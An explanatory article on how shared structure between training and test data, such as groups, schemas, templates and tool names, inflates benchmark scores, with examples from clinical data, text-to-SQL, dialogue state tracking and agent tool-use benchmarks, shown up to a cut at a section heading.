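# Hidden overlap between training and test data, and how to build splits that test unseen conditions

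## What does a train/test split promise, and how does shared structure break the promise?

A train/test split divides a dataset into a part that a model learns from and a part that its developers score it on afterwards. Almost every machine learning benchmark, meaning a public dataset with a fixed scoring rule, relies on one. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. Without a split, a program that only repeated stored answers would score perfectly on its training examples, even though it could predict nothing useful about any others. The *Cross-validation* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, begins with this case.

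Most benchmarks have three parts. Developers fit the model to the training part and use the validation part to make choices, such as when to stop training or which settings to keep. Each choice favours whatever happened to do well on the validation examples, which inflates the validation score, so developers also need a test part that played no role in those choices. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) counts any data that helped to decide when training stops as development data, whatever developers call them. When data are scarce, researchers often replace the fixed validation part with cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five folds and train five times, leaving out a different fold each time. They score each model on the fold it was not trained on and average the five scores.

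The usual way to divide data into training and test sets is a random split, which assigns each example by chance. This method assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that the same process produced all of them and earlier examples did not affect later ones. If so, the test examples can stand in for future data, and the average error on them is a fair estimate of the error in use. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, describes independence as a "warranty" on the test error that no longer holds once the test sample depends on the training sample. The scikit-learn guide adds that the i.i.d. assumption rarely holds in practice.

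### A pile of invoices

Suppose a firm has 5,000 scanned invoices from 40 suppliers and wants a program that finds the amount due on each. The invoices from one supplier form a *group*, a set of examples with a common origin or form. A *condition* is a circumstance over which the score should generalise. If the firm expects to take on new suppliers, the condition is a supplier whose invoices the program was not trained on. Each supplier's invoices come from a billing database, and the *schema* is the description of that database, which here includes a table of customers, a table of invoices with date and amount fields, and a link from each invoice to a customer. The printed form is a *template*, a fixed pattern that yields many examples when its blanks are filled in.

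Suppose we split the invoices at random into training and test parts. No invoice is in both, and a search for duplicates finds nothing. But supplier 17 always prints the amount in the bottom right corner under a blue line, and both parts contain its invoices. The blue line is *shared structure*, meaning something common to training and test examples that helps prediction and would be absent in a new condition. *Leakage* is information that the model gets in training but would not have in the use the score should predict. Supplier 17's layout is leakage if the program will read invoices from new suppliers, but not if it will keep reading invoices from the same 40, because then it should learn their layouts.

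### Drawing the group before the example

Statisticians describe such data with a model in two steps. First draw a group g from a population of groups G. Then draw examples x from that group's own distribution D_g:

g ~ G, then x ~ D_g

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) gives the everyday example of a study that samples classrooms within a city and then several children within each classroom. The children may be independent draws within their classroom, but they are not independent across the whole dataset. Classmates share a teacher and a neighbourhood, so one child's result carries information about another's. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, apply the same two-step model to proteins and drug molecules and derive a splitting algorithm from it. Each group is a family of related molecules, and often nobody has recorded which ones are related.

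Under a random split, most test examples share a group with a training example, even when groups have only a few members. In an 80/20 split, if a test example's group has one other member, that member is in the training set 80 percent of the time. With three other members, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or above 99 percent. The score therefore estimates performance on new examples from groups already seen in training. A *group-disjoint split*, which keeps each group entirely in one part, estimates performance on new groups instead.

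Performance on groups already in the training data and performance on new groups are both legitimate things to measure. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on prediction intervals, distinguishes predicting the first student from a school absent from the data from predicting the next student at a school that already has a few on record. The two tasks need different methods, because a method built for unseen schools cannot use the data on students already there. In medicine, *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes diagnosis, where the patient is new, from prognosis, where the model follows a known patient through time. Baygin and colleagues likewise say that a split mixing hospitals is appropriate when the model will serve that same mixture, but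 that it supports no claim about a new hospital. The mistake is to report performance on old groups as performance on new ones. Averaging over a hundred random splits does not correct it, because the average is steadier but still measures performance on old groups.

### Twenty sources, one hundred rows each

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A dataset has 20 sources with 100 rows each. Each row's outcome is y = a + e, where a is an effect shared by all rows from the same source and e is noise drawn separately for each row. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so y has variance 2. A simple predictor identifies each row's source and returns the average outcome of that source's training rows.

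The score is the out-of-sample R². *The out-of-sample R^2* (2023) defines it as one minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to that of a baseline that ignores the inputs. A perfect model scores 1, a model that predicts only as well as the overall average scores 0, and a worse model has a negative score.

Split the rows at random, 80/20. Each source then has about 80 training rows, and the predictor's stored average for it is a + ē, where ē is the mean of 80 noise terms and has variance 1/80. On a test row from the same source the source effect cancels:

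error = (a + e) − (a + ē) = e − ē

The noise in the test row is independent of the noise in the training rows, so the variances add.

mean squared error = 1 + 1/80 = 1.0125

R² = 1 − 1.0125/2 ≈ 0.49

Exact knowledge of every source effect would earn 0.50, so the predictor looks nearly as good as any predictor could be. (With only 20 sources the figure comes out nearer 0.48 on average, since 20 effects spread around their own mean by 0.95 rather than 1.)

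Suppose the predictor now trains on 16 whole sources and is tested on the other four. It has no stored average for any test row, so the best it can return is the average of all its training rows. That is the baseline, so R² is 0. Measured against the true variance of 2, R² is −0.03, because the average of 16 sources misses the true mean with a variance of about 1/16, which raises the error to 2.06.

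Both calculations use the same data and the same predictor. On a random split, a lookup of this kind generally scores about the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Here that share is one half. If the source effects had four times the variance of the noise, the lookup would score about 0.8 on a random split and still zero on a new source.

Saeb and colleagues give a clinical example in which a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy subjects walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, two Parkinson's patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person contributes ten records. When the records are split at random, the training set contains other records from each test subject, so the model can recognise the person by walking speed and reaches 100 percent accuracy. When whole people are held out, accuracy is roughly 50 percent,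 no better than guessing.

A real example comes from cancer pharmacology, where models predict how strongly a drug suppresses a line of tumour cells. The standard score is the correlation between prediction and measurement over all pairs of drug and cell line. For drugs absent from training, published models reach about 0.51. Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, calculated that a predictor returning each drug's average, whatever the cell line, would score 0.837. A real model could not have that average for an unseen drug. Under a fully random split, however, nearly every test drug has other measurements in training, so a model can learn the drug's average from them. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* credits Szalai and colleagues with identifying this combination of drug-specific averages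 and fully random splits as a source of inflated scores.

### Grouped data do not always mislead

The gap closes if the invented predictor can't identify the source or if the source doesn't matter to the outcome. Karim and Hossain (2026) tested this by simulation in *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter*. They generated populations of 400 clusters, sampled 60 whole clusters at a time, and compared two kinds of cross-validation with the model's true performance on the clusters left out of the sample. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases.

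Folds made of whole clusters gave performance estimates close to the true values. Random folds overestimated performance more as the model's predictions became more alike within clusters. The error was negligible at an intraclass correlation of 0.10, +0.011 at 0.39 and +0.024 at 0.62. Random folds did not overestimate performance when clusters differed in their outcomes but the inputs carried no information about the cluster, and the overestimate was negligible when the inputs clustered but the outcome had no cluster effect of its own. Karim and Hossain also compared the two kinds of fold on three American health surveys, where the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.04, and found no difference above 0.004.

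These biases are much smaller than those in the source example, probably because a logistic model with eight inputs has little capacity to memorise 60 clusters. The random forest, a more flexible learner, did worst in the same simulations. Saeb and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulation. With few subjects, increasing the differences between people hardly raised the error under random splitting but steeply raised the error on new people. The gap narrowed as the number of subjects grew from 4 to 32, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

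*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents a disagreement between the Saeb team and two of its paper's reviewers over the advice to split by person. Max Little argued that clustering does not imply dependence. If each record is an independent draw from a mixture of persons, a random split satisfies the textbook assumption, while holding out whole persons breaks it by giving the training and test parts different distributions. In one set of Parkinson's data, he found this mismatch for every person left out. He added that a model may do badly on a new person because holding that person out removes a necessary pattern from the training data, which would make the score from a split by person too low.

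Little's mathematics is right. In the two-step model, his mixture is the result of fixing the list of people, and a random split gives the correct answer for further records from those people. But a clinic that diagnoses strangers draws new people, so it will face the mismatch he objects to. Gaël Varoquaux explained that the expected error must average over subjects when they are new and take the subject as given when they are known. In their reply to Little, the researchers he had criticized wrote that, on a small dataset split by record, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of the patients' noses.

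Little makes a better point about confounds. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can appear to diagnose the disease by detecting age, and splitting by person does not fix this. Varoquaux agreed that changing the split can measure the effect of a confound but cannot remove it.

### Where shared structure sits among the kinds of leakage

The broadest survey of such errors is Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They collected 22 papers that had found errors in the use of machine learning across 17 scientific fields. Leakage turned up in every field, and the errors affected 294 published studies. They call this a lower bound, partly because most reviewers had read the studies without checking the code. DataEval's software documentation page *Data Leakage* gives the number as 329, which comes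 from the 2022 preprint. The two researchers have since kept a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which by May 2024 had reached 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Their taxonomy groups eight types of leakage into three families.

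| Family | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1: training and test data not cleanly separate | L1.1 No test set | Scoring a model on its own training data |
| | L1.2 Joint preprocessing | Copying rare cases to balance the data before the split |
| | L1.3 Joint feature selection | Choosing inputs with the test rows in view |
| | L1.4 Duplicates | The same record in both parts |
| L2: illegitimate features | (no subtypes) | Predicting high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs |
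| L3: test data not from the population of the claim | L3.1 Temporal leakage | Test data older than the training data |
| | L3.2 Non-independence | Tissue images of one patient in both parts |
| | L3.3 Sampling bias | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

Shared structure belongs under L3.2 in Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy, which counts dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns a distribution with the same dependence. This exception matches the two-step model. Shared structure overlaps with duplication, and the DataEval page describes non-independence as near-duplication at the level of patients or scenes instead of single records. Sampling bias is a separate problem, because a split can hold out whole hospitals and still mislead if all the hospitals are of one kind.

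The running list marks non-independence for 11 of its 41 papers, including the satellite-imaging entry, where it affected all 17 studies reviewed. *Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026) measured how much different types of leakage inflate a score, using controlled experiments on 2,047 datasets. The inflation ranged from under 0.005 AUC for estimation leakage to over 0.07 for memorisation in extreme settings. Estimation leakage includes the preprocessing errors that textbooks warn about, such as scaling the inputs with statistics from all rows.

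Kapoor and Narayanan regard non-independence as a hard problem in general, because researchers often do not know how their data points depend on each other. A hospital's file has a column for the patient number, but a collection of company databases has no column showing which companies lay out their customer tables the same way.

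## How can a database or service with a new name have a schema the model has already seen?

Benchmarks meant to test models on new databases or services usually split them by name and call a test source "unseen" if its name is not in the training list. This check keeps the rows of a test source out of training, but it cannot detect when two sources with different names have the same schema, which a model uses to write queries or fill in requests.

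Suppose two suppliers from the invoice example bought the same billing software. One calls its database "northfield" and the other "harrow_accounts", but the software created the same customer and invoice tables, linked in the same way, in both. If one database goes into training and the other into the test, the database names don't overlap, but every table and field in the test database also occurs in training. A model can then answer "Which customers owe more than 500 euros?" by repeating a query it learned on the other supplier's data.

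The copy need not be exact. If the second supplier adds a discount field or renames "amount" to "total", the two schemas fail an exact-match check even though they are nearly identical. Schemas that differ overall can also share parts. For example, most business software has a table of users with a name and an email address. So an "unseen" schema with no exact copy in the training data may still closely resemble a training schema or consist largely of familiar parts.

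### Merging before splitting

Exact copies of a schema are the easiest case to fix. They matter in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Text-to-SQL datasets may hold out questions, queries or whole databases. In *Did You Ask a Good Question?*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2020) held out schemas. Their benchmark, TriageSQL, tests whether a model can distinguish questions that a database can answer from four kinds that it can't. It combines about 20 existing datasets and has 390,000 questions and 34,000 databases. Combining so many datasets makes copies likely. Three of the sources, Spider, SParC and CoSQL, have only 162 different databases between them.

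Zhang and colleagues therefore first merged all databases that had the same schema, whatever their source, and pooled their questions. They then randomly drew 80 percent of the resulting databases for training and development and kept the rest as candidates for the test. If they had split first, two copies from different sources could have landed on opposite sides. Merging put each schema in a single group, which made the split schema-disjoint.

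This handles only exact matches between schemas, and TriageSQL shows how easily near-copies arise. To create unanswerable questions, TriageSQL deleted one to three columns that a question needed. Models might then have learned that a missing column means "unanswerable", so it also deleted unneeded columns from the schemas of some answerable questions. A schema with a missing column no longer matches its original exactly, so the two are sure to land on the same side of the split only if schemas are grouped by the database they came from.

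One current text-to-SQL corpus stores each unique schema once, under an identifier, and every question refers to its schema by that identifier. The corpus has 4,268 training schemas, 209 test schemas and about 111,000 questions, or roughly 25 per schema. The split assigns each schema, with all its questions, to either training or test. This keeps exact copies of a schema from appearing in both, but detecting near-copies requires a schema fingerprint or another measure of similarity.

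### Old names in new services

Researchers have studied shared parts most closely in dialogue systems, the assistants that book a table or move money on request. Google researchers released the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) in 2019 so that developers could train one assistant to work with any service. Each service has a schema that lists its intents (the actions a user can ask for) and its slots (the information those actions need). For example, a restaurant service has an intent "FindRestaurants" and slots such as city and cuisine. The model reads the name and a short English description of each intent and slot along with the conversation, so in principle a developer can add a service by writing a schema, without retraining the model.

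The main task on SGD is dialogue state tracking. After each turn, the model must list what the user has settled so far, for example day = Friday, time = 7pm, guests = 1. The usual score, joint goal accuracy, is the percentage of turns on which every slot value is right. *SGD-QA* (Zhang, Noroozi and colleagues, 2021) reports that 78 percent of the test set comes from services absent from training. In a public challenge on the dataset, the winning team reached 87 percent overall, with 92 percent on seen services and 85 percent on unseen ones. The seven-point gap suggested that the problem of handling new services was nearly solved.

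The SGD-QA paper also notes that seen and unseen services "can share similar slots and functionality". In *SGD-X*, Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2022) found that 71 percent of intent names and 65 percent of slot names in the "unseen" test schemas exactly match names in the training schemas. The descriptions are uniform too. For example, every description of a yes/no slot starts with either "Boolean flag" or "Whether". A small group of people wrote all the schemas without variety as an explicit goal, and a list of service names does not show this shared authorship.

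Lee and colleagues found the same problem in MultiWOZ, an older dialogue dataset. Researchers use it to test models on new domains by training on all domains except one, such as hotels or taxis, and scoring on the one left out. Between 60 and 100 percent of the slot names in the held-out domain also occur in the training domains. This is expected because a taxi ride and a train journey both need a departure point and a destination.

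### Five rewrites of every schema

To find out how much the uniform wording mattered, Lee and colleagues had more than 400 crowdworkers rewrite all 45 SGD schemas, and used the results to build five variants of each, called SGD-X. Workers wrote short new names after reading only the descriptions, and usually wrote new descriptions after reading only the names. The researchers checked the answers by hand and kept five per item. They sorted these by distance from the original, using character edits for names and word overlap for descriptions, and assembled variants v1 (closest) to v5 (farthest). On average, only 8 percent of the slot names and 2 percent of the intent names in the rewritten unseen schemas occur in training.

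They then trained two of the best state trackers of the time on the original SGD and tested them on the same dialogues with the rewritten schemas. One, SGP-DST, combines four copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The other, T5DST, fine-tunes Google's later T5 model. The table gives joint goal accuracy, and the SGD-X column is the average over the five variants.

| Model | Test services | Original SGD | SGD-X | Relative change |
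|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGP-DST | All | 60.5 | 49.9 | −17.6% |
| | Seen | 80.1 | 60.7 | −24.3% |
| | Unseen | 54.0 | 46.3 | −14.3% |
| T5DST | All | 72.6 | 64.0 | −11.9% |
| | Seen | 89.7 | 79.3 | −11.6% |
| | Unseen | 66.9 | 58.9 | −12.0% |

The losses tended to grow with distance from the original wording, and on their worst variants the models lost 28 and 19 percent. SGP-DST's developers had reported 72.2 on the original test, but Lee and colleagues could reproduce only 60.5, so its absolute scores are less trustworthy than the change. T5DST made a typical error on a payment service. It correctly filled the original slot "payment method" with "credit card", but when variant v5 named the slot "money withdrawal source", it filled in "app balance". The researchers suspect that "withdrawal" led the model to "balance" because both words occur in the banking schema it had trained on.

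An average over variants hides whether a model fails on the same turns each time or changes its answer with the wording. Schema sensitivity (SS) measures the second. Let M(t,k) be the score on turn t under variant k, m(t) the mean of that score over the K = 5 variants, and T the set of turns:

SS = (1/|T|) · Σₜ s(t)/m(t), where s(t) = √( Σₖ (M(t,k) − m(t))² / (K − 1) )

Schema sensitivity (SS) is the standard deviation across variants divided by the mean, calculated for each turn and averaged over all turns. Joint goal accuracy on a single turn is 0 or 1. A turn that the model gets right under four of the five wordings has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so it contributes 0.56. A turn that it gets right under only one has the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.2, so it contributes 2.24. A turn that it always gets wrong has no spread and must count as zero, so a uniformly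 bad model can look stable. Lee and colleagues saw this on one difficult flight service, and they expect accuracy to remain the main score. Multiplied by 100, sensitivity was 51.9 for SGP-DST and 40.4 for T5DST.

They also tried an easy remedy, using Google Translate to turn each training schema into Mandarin, Korean and Japanese and back, which gave three more wordings to train on. Some of these were wrong (the Korean round trip turned "amount" into "sheep"), and most stayed close to the original. Even so, accuracy on SGD-X rose from 49.9 to 54.1 for SGP-DST and from 64.0 to 70.8 for T5DST, and sensitivity fell by about a sixth for both. Training on the crowdworkers' own rewrites raised accuracy to 66.2 and 73.3. The researchers treat this as a rough upper limit, because those models had trained on the exact test wording of the seen services.

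### What the drop measures

Lee and colleagues conclude that SGD overestimates how well models generalise to real schemas. Their results support this for schemas in an unfamiliar style, but do not show how many points the shared names were worth, because accuracy also fell on seen services when only the schema's wording changed. SGP-DST lost 19 points on seen services and 8 on unseen ones, and T5DST lost 10 and 8. On seen services, the rewording replaced text that the models had trained on word for word. On unseen services, it removed both the shared names and the familiar style of description, and may also have made some of the text harder to understand. For example, one accepted rewrite turned "FindHomeByArea" into "SearchByLocation", which no longer mentions homes.

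D3ST, a later model, helps separate the effect of shared names from that of shared descriptions, because its prompt replaces slot and intent names with arbitrary numbers and keeps only the descriptions. *Grounding Description-Driven Dialogue State Trackers with Knowledge-Seeking Turns* (Coca, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) reports that D3ST's accuracy fell from 69.8 on SGD to 56.5 on SGD-X. Shared names cannot have helped this model, so the whole 13-point loss comes from the descriptions. The counts of 71 and 65 percent are therefore better read as a sign that the same people wrote everything than as a measure of how much the overlap affects accuracy.

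Harder text probably explains only part of the drop in score. D3ST scored 50.8 on the rewritten schemas of unseen services, but 62.1 after Coca and colleagues trained it on crowdworkers' rewrites of the training schemas. The rewritten test schemas must therefore contain enough information for at least that score. However, the same crowd wrote both the added training text and the test text, so the two may share habits, as the original SGD schemas do. Another version avoided this problem because it was trained without any rewrites. It added slot names and example questions, such as "In which location should I check?", to the descriptions and scored 65.6, but someone has to supply such questions for each new service.

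A cleaner test would rewrite the slot names in two batches. About a third of the slot names in the unseen schemas do not occur in training, so rewriting those removes no overlap, and any loss in accuracy measures only sensitivity to wording. The extra loss from rewriting the other two thirds would measure how much the overlap helps. The test would not show how much overlap is realistic. Developers who have never met also call a slot "city" or "date", and the crowdworkers who invented names for SGD-X could not see the originals. The overlap for a real new service may be higher than 8 percent and is probably lower than 65 percent, so the accuracy to expect in use plausibly lies between the scores at those two levels.

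### Seen, partly unseen and fully unseen

A single "unseen" score also mixes services that are new to different degrees. SGD groups its services into domains, and one domain can contain several, such as "restaurants_1" and "restaurants_2", each with its own schema. In *Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, Du, Oraby and colleagues (2020) reworked SGD into a task in which the model reads a schema and writes the assistant's reply. They reported results separately for services that were seen (the service occurred in training), partly unseen (only its domain did) and fully unseen (neither did). The table shows results for their three models, each trained with the full schema. BLEU measures word overlap with human replies (higher is better). Slot error counts missing, repeated or invented slots as a share of all slots (lower is better).

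| Model | Seen: BLEU / slot error | Partly unseen: BLEU / slot error | Fully unseen: BLEU / slot error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 0.57 / 0.12 | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.27 |
| CVAE | 0.61 / 0.09 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.45 / 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 / 0.04 | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.22 / 0.58 |

The gap between seen and partly unseen services is large for all three models, even though a partly unseen service has a close relative in training. The last column covers only one alarm service with ten test items, which is too little to support a similar conclusion and is also why CVAE appears to do better in a new domain than in a familiar one. A new domain also doesn't guarantee new slot names, as MultiWOZ shows, so the tiers need a count of shared names beside them.

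### Tools for agents

The same question applies to language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as a calendar or a payment service. Models now access many tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, Schlapbach (2026) matches the protocol's parts to those of SGD. An intent corresponds to a tool, required slots correspond to the tool's required inputs, and both formats include plain-language descriptions. A tool can therefore be "unseen" in all the ways that a dialogue service can.

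Some researchers train on a benchmark's own tools. In *GENESISFUNC*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) generated training dialogues around 1,000 tools from the evaluation set of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on those dialogues. They therefore label BFCL "in-domain" and treat two other benchmarks, API-Bank and ACEBench, as out-of-domain. When they added ACEBench's tool definitions to the pool and generated new dialogues with them, accuracy on ACEBench rose from 78.6 to 81.9, while accuracy on API-Bank rose only from 64.8 to 65.1. The gain of about three points on ACEBench is similar to their model's lead on BFCL over ToolACE-8B, an earlier specialised model, which was 2.3 points on one part of the benchmark and 3.1 on the other. Much of that lead may therefore come from training on BFCL's tools. The model's lead on API-Bank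 was larger, at 8.6 points, and familiar tool definitions do not obviously explain it.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on familiar tools with new names. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier Alibaba model, to answer questions about places in Beijing with twelve lookup and calculation tools. The test questions drew on separate records, so a check for shared records would have found none, but the tools were the same and the success rate was close to perfect. They then replaced each tool's name with a random label such as "Tool_2A3D" and left its description unchanged. They compared a model trained to imitate worked examples with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Both lost accuracy, but the model trained by imitation lost more and called the wrong tool more often.

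A harsher test kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid using it. The model without imitation training scored 30 points lower than on the unchanged task, and the model with it scored 50 points lower, so imitation had made the dependence on names worse. The loss on this test was largest early in training, at 68 points after 200 steps, although Lv and colleagues describe the damage as growing with further training. Rewriting tool names and documentation in the training data, a remedy that resembles back-translation, cut the loss from 50 points to 15, and adding examples of failed calls and impossible tasks cut it to 4.

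Holding out a tool's function is harder than holding out its name. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks in simulated apps. AppWorld's official split holds out every task that needs Amazon or Gmail. The tools of those apps are new to the agent, but many of their functions are not. Searching for products on Amazon, for example, resembles searching for songs on Spotify. After ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent made poor use of this resemblance. Its internal representations grouped calls by app, and it tried unrelated tools before it reached a useful one. Fang and colleagues added a training objective that pulls together calls with the same function. Success on the held-out apps rose from 56.8 to 64.8 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 61.2 to 70.0 percent for one with 9 billion. The "unseen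 tools" test therefore largely measures the ability to carry a known function over to a new app, which is the right thing to measure if the agent will meet new apps with familiar functions.

Their results also show that a score gap between seen and unseen tools need not come from novelty. Four general models that received no training on AppWorld in the experiment, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also scored 3 to 15 points lower on the Amazon and Gmail tasks, probably because those tasks are harder. On a second benchmark, FTRL, Fang and colleagues held out five subject domains. The same four models scored higher on the held-out part, as did most of the trained ones. That part has only 32 queries, so a single query can move the average by up to 3 points, and the new objective gained 3.6 points. The team also tuned its settings on the FTRL test data, as an earlier paper had done, so these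 are validation scores.

A stricter test on FTRL excluded three of its nine function classes from training: calculating, analysing and identifying. On queries that needed those functions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 after ordinary training and 60.4 with the added objective. This 3.7-point gain is about the same as the gain on new domains with familiar functions. The two experiments use different queries, so we can't use their absolute scores to judge how much harder a new function is than a new name for an old one.

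## Does a text-to-SQL split hold out the question, the query or the database?

Text-to-SQL datasets come with splits that hold out questions, queries or databases, and one program described below scores 80 percent under one of these splits and zero under another. Researchers changed how they split the data several times, and after each change someone found another kind of overlap between training and test.

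The billing database from the invoice example can illustrate the layers. Take this question and its query:

*Which customers have an invoice above 500 euros?*

```
SELECT customer.name
FROM customer JOIN invoice ON invoice.customer_id = customer.id
WHERE invoice.amount > 500
```

The query matches each invoice to its customer, keeps the invoices above 500 and returns the customers' names. A *question split* divides question-query pairs at random. A *query split* keeps all questions with the same query together, ignoring values such as 500. A *template split* also ignores the names of tables and columns. A *database split* keeps all questions about one database together. The table shows which other questions could be in the training set if the pair above is in the test set.

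| Possible training question | Question split | Query split | Template split | Database split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "List clients with a bill over 500 euros" (same query) | yes | no | no | no |
| "Which customers have an invoice above 900 euros?" (new value) | yes | no | no | no |
| "Which suppliers have a contract longer than 12 months?" (same database and query shape, other tables) | yes | yes | no | no |
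| "Which singers have a song longer than 5 minutes?" (same query shape, other database) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "How many invoices date from May?" (same database, other query shape) | yes | yes | yes | no |

### A program that cannot write a new query

Early datasets mostly used a question split. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) counted the distinct queries in nine datasets after replacing the values with placeholders. GeoQuery, on American geography, has 877 questions but only 246 queries. Advising, which they built from students' questions about university courses, has 4,570 questions and 211 queries, nearly 22 questions for each query. A random split of such data puts almost every query in the training set, so a model can answer a test question by recognising which known query fits it.

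They then built a program that can do only that. It replaces the values in every training query with blanks and keeps the resulting list. For each new question, a small neural network picks a query from the list and marks the words in the question that belong in its blanks. For the invoice question, it would pick the query ending in "invoice.amount >" and copy 500 into the blank. The program cannot produce a query that isn't on its list, so it must score zero on a query split.

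The table compares this baseline with three neural systems. The copying network translates the question into SQL word by word and can copy words from the question. Dong and Lapata's system (2016) builds its output as a tree, and the system by Iyer and colleagues (2017) adds paraphrased questions to its training data. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the question split, then on the query split.

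| Dataset | Questions / queries | Baseline | Copying network | Dong and Lapata | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 4,570 / 211 | 80 / 0 | 70 / 0 | 46 / 2 | 41 / 1 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5,280 / 947 | 46 / 0 | 51 / 32 | 46 / 23 | 45 / 17 |
| GeoQuery | 877 / 246 | 57 / 0 | 71 / 20 | 62 / 31 | 66 / 40 |
| Restaurants | 378 / 23 | 95 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 11 | 100 / 8 |
| Scholar (publications) | 817 / 193 | 52 / 0 | 59 / 5 | 44 / 6 | 44 / 3 |
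| Academic (publications) | 196 / 185 | 0 / 0 | 81 / 74 | 63 / 54 | 76 / 70 |
| IMDB (films) | 131 / 89 | 0 / 0 | 26 / 9 | 6 / 2 | 10 / 4 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 128 / 110 | 1 / 0 | 12 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 6 |

The baseline beat every neural system on Advising and came within five points of the best on ATIS and Restaurants. It failed on the last three datasets, even under the question split. Those datasets have at most 1.5 questions per query, so the query it needed was rarely on its list.

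The neural systems could in principle write new queries, but on some datasets they rarely did. Under Advising's query split, the copying network got five of 705 test questions right, and for 675 others it wrote a query that belonged to a different question in the dataset. Repetition in the training data did not cause this, since accuracy on the query split stayed the same or fell when Finegan-Dollak and colleagues kept only one question per query in four of the datasets. On Academic, the copying network's accuracy fell only from 81% on the question split to 74% on the query split. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect this is because Academic's questions are so regular. Every one starts with "return me", names a field and then adds any conditions, so a new query is mostly a rearrangement of familiar parts.

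### When are two queries the same?

A query split needs a rule for which queries count as identical. SQL offers many ways to write the same request, so a split that compares raw text could put two versions of the invoice query on opposite sides. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues therefore put the fields, tables and conditions of every query in alphabetical order and standardised the short names that queries give to tables. They also searched by hand for equivalent questions with different SQL, and in ATIS alone they found 141 sets covering 380 queries.

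The choice of output language changes the groups too. ATIS and GeoQuery also have versions with answers in a logical notation, which stays closer to the wording of the question. For example, "what flights do you have from bwi to sfo" and "i need a reservation from bwi to sfo" have the same SQL but different logical forms, because only the first mentions flights. When the team retrained an existing system on the logical forms, switching from a question split to a query split made little difference. They conclude that the more literal notation encourages a model to learn how queries are composed. But the split by logical form may simply have left questions with the same meaning on both sides.

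Much repetition remains even when values are ignored. The same team also counted the patterns left after removing table and column names as well as values. GeoQuery's 246 queries reduce to 98 patterns. WikiSQL, a far larger set of questions about single Wikipedia tables, has 80,654 questions and 77,840 distinct queries, but only 488 patterns. One pattern, which returns a column from the rows where another column has a given value, covers 42,816 questions, or 53 percent. A query split of WikiSQL would hold out almost nothing that a question split does not.

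Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, mask names as well as values when they build their template split. Under their rule, the invoice query becomes roughly "select an attribute from two joined tables where an attribute exceeds a number", and the questions about suppliers and singers fall into the same group. This is stricter than masking only the values, because queries that match after masking the values still match after masking the names too. Every template split is therefore also a query split, but not every query split is a template split. They point out that earlier template splits masked only the values, so training and test could share a query's whole structure as long as the tables differed.

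### Sharing every template on purpose

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommended reporting both the question split and the stricter query split, because the question split is the right test when a dataset covers everything users will ask about one database. A hospital with one records system and a fairly stable set of questions comes close to this case.

*EHRSQL* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) is a text-to-SQL dataset based on what 222 staff members of a Korean university hospital said they look up in patient records. The researchers reduced the answers to 230 question templates, such as "Count the number of hospital visits of patient [number]", and linked the 174 answerable ones to two public databases of intensive-care records. People and paraphrasing models reworded the templates, and a program filled in times and values. Every answerable template appears in the training, validation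 and test parts, so an answerable test question can have new wording or a new time expression but never a new template. The test has one condition that the training part lacks. A third of its questions cannot be answered from the database, and the model must recognise when to decline.

Their baseline was T5, which they fine-tuned on the training part. With no option to decline, it answered 95 percent of the answerable test questions on one database correctly, whether or not its input included the schema. The model had evidently learned the tables and columns from the training queries, which would not help in a hospital with a different records system. They also tried a model trained on other databases. Its output format could express the queries for only 107 of the 1,515 answerable validation questions, and it got five of those right. The results come from different models and different questions,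 so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of familiarity with the database.

### Old parts in new combinations

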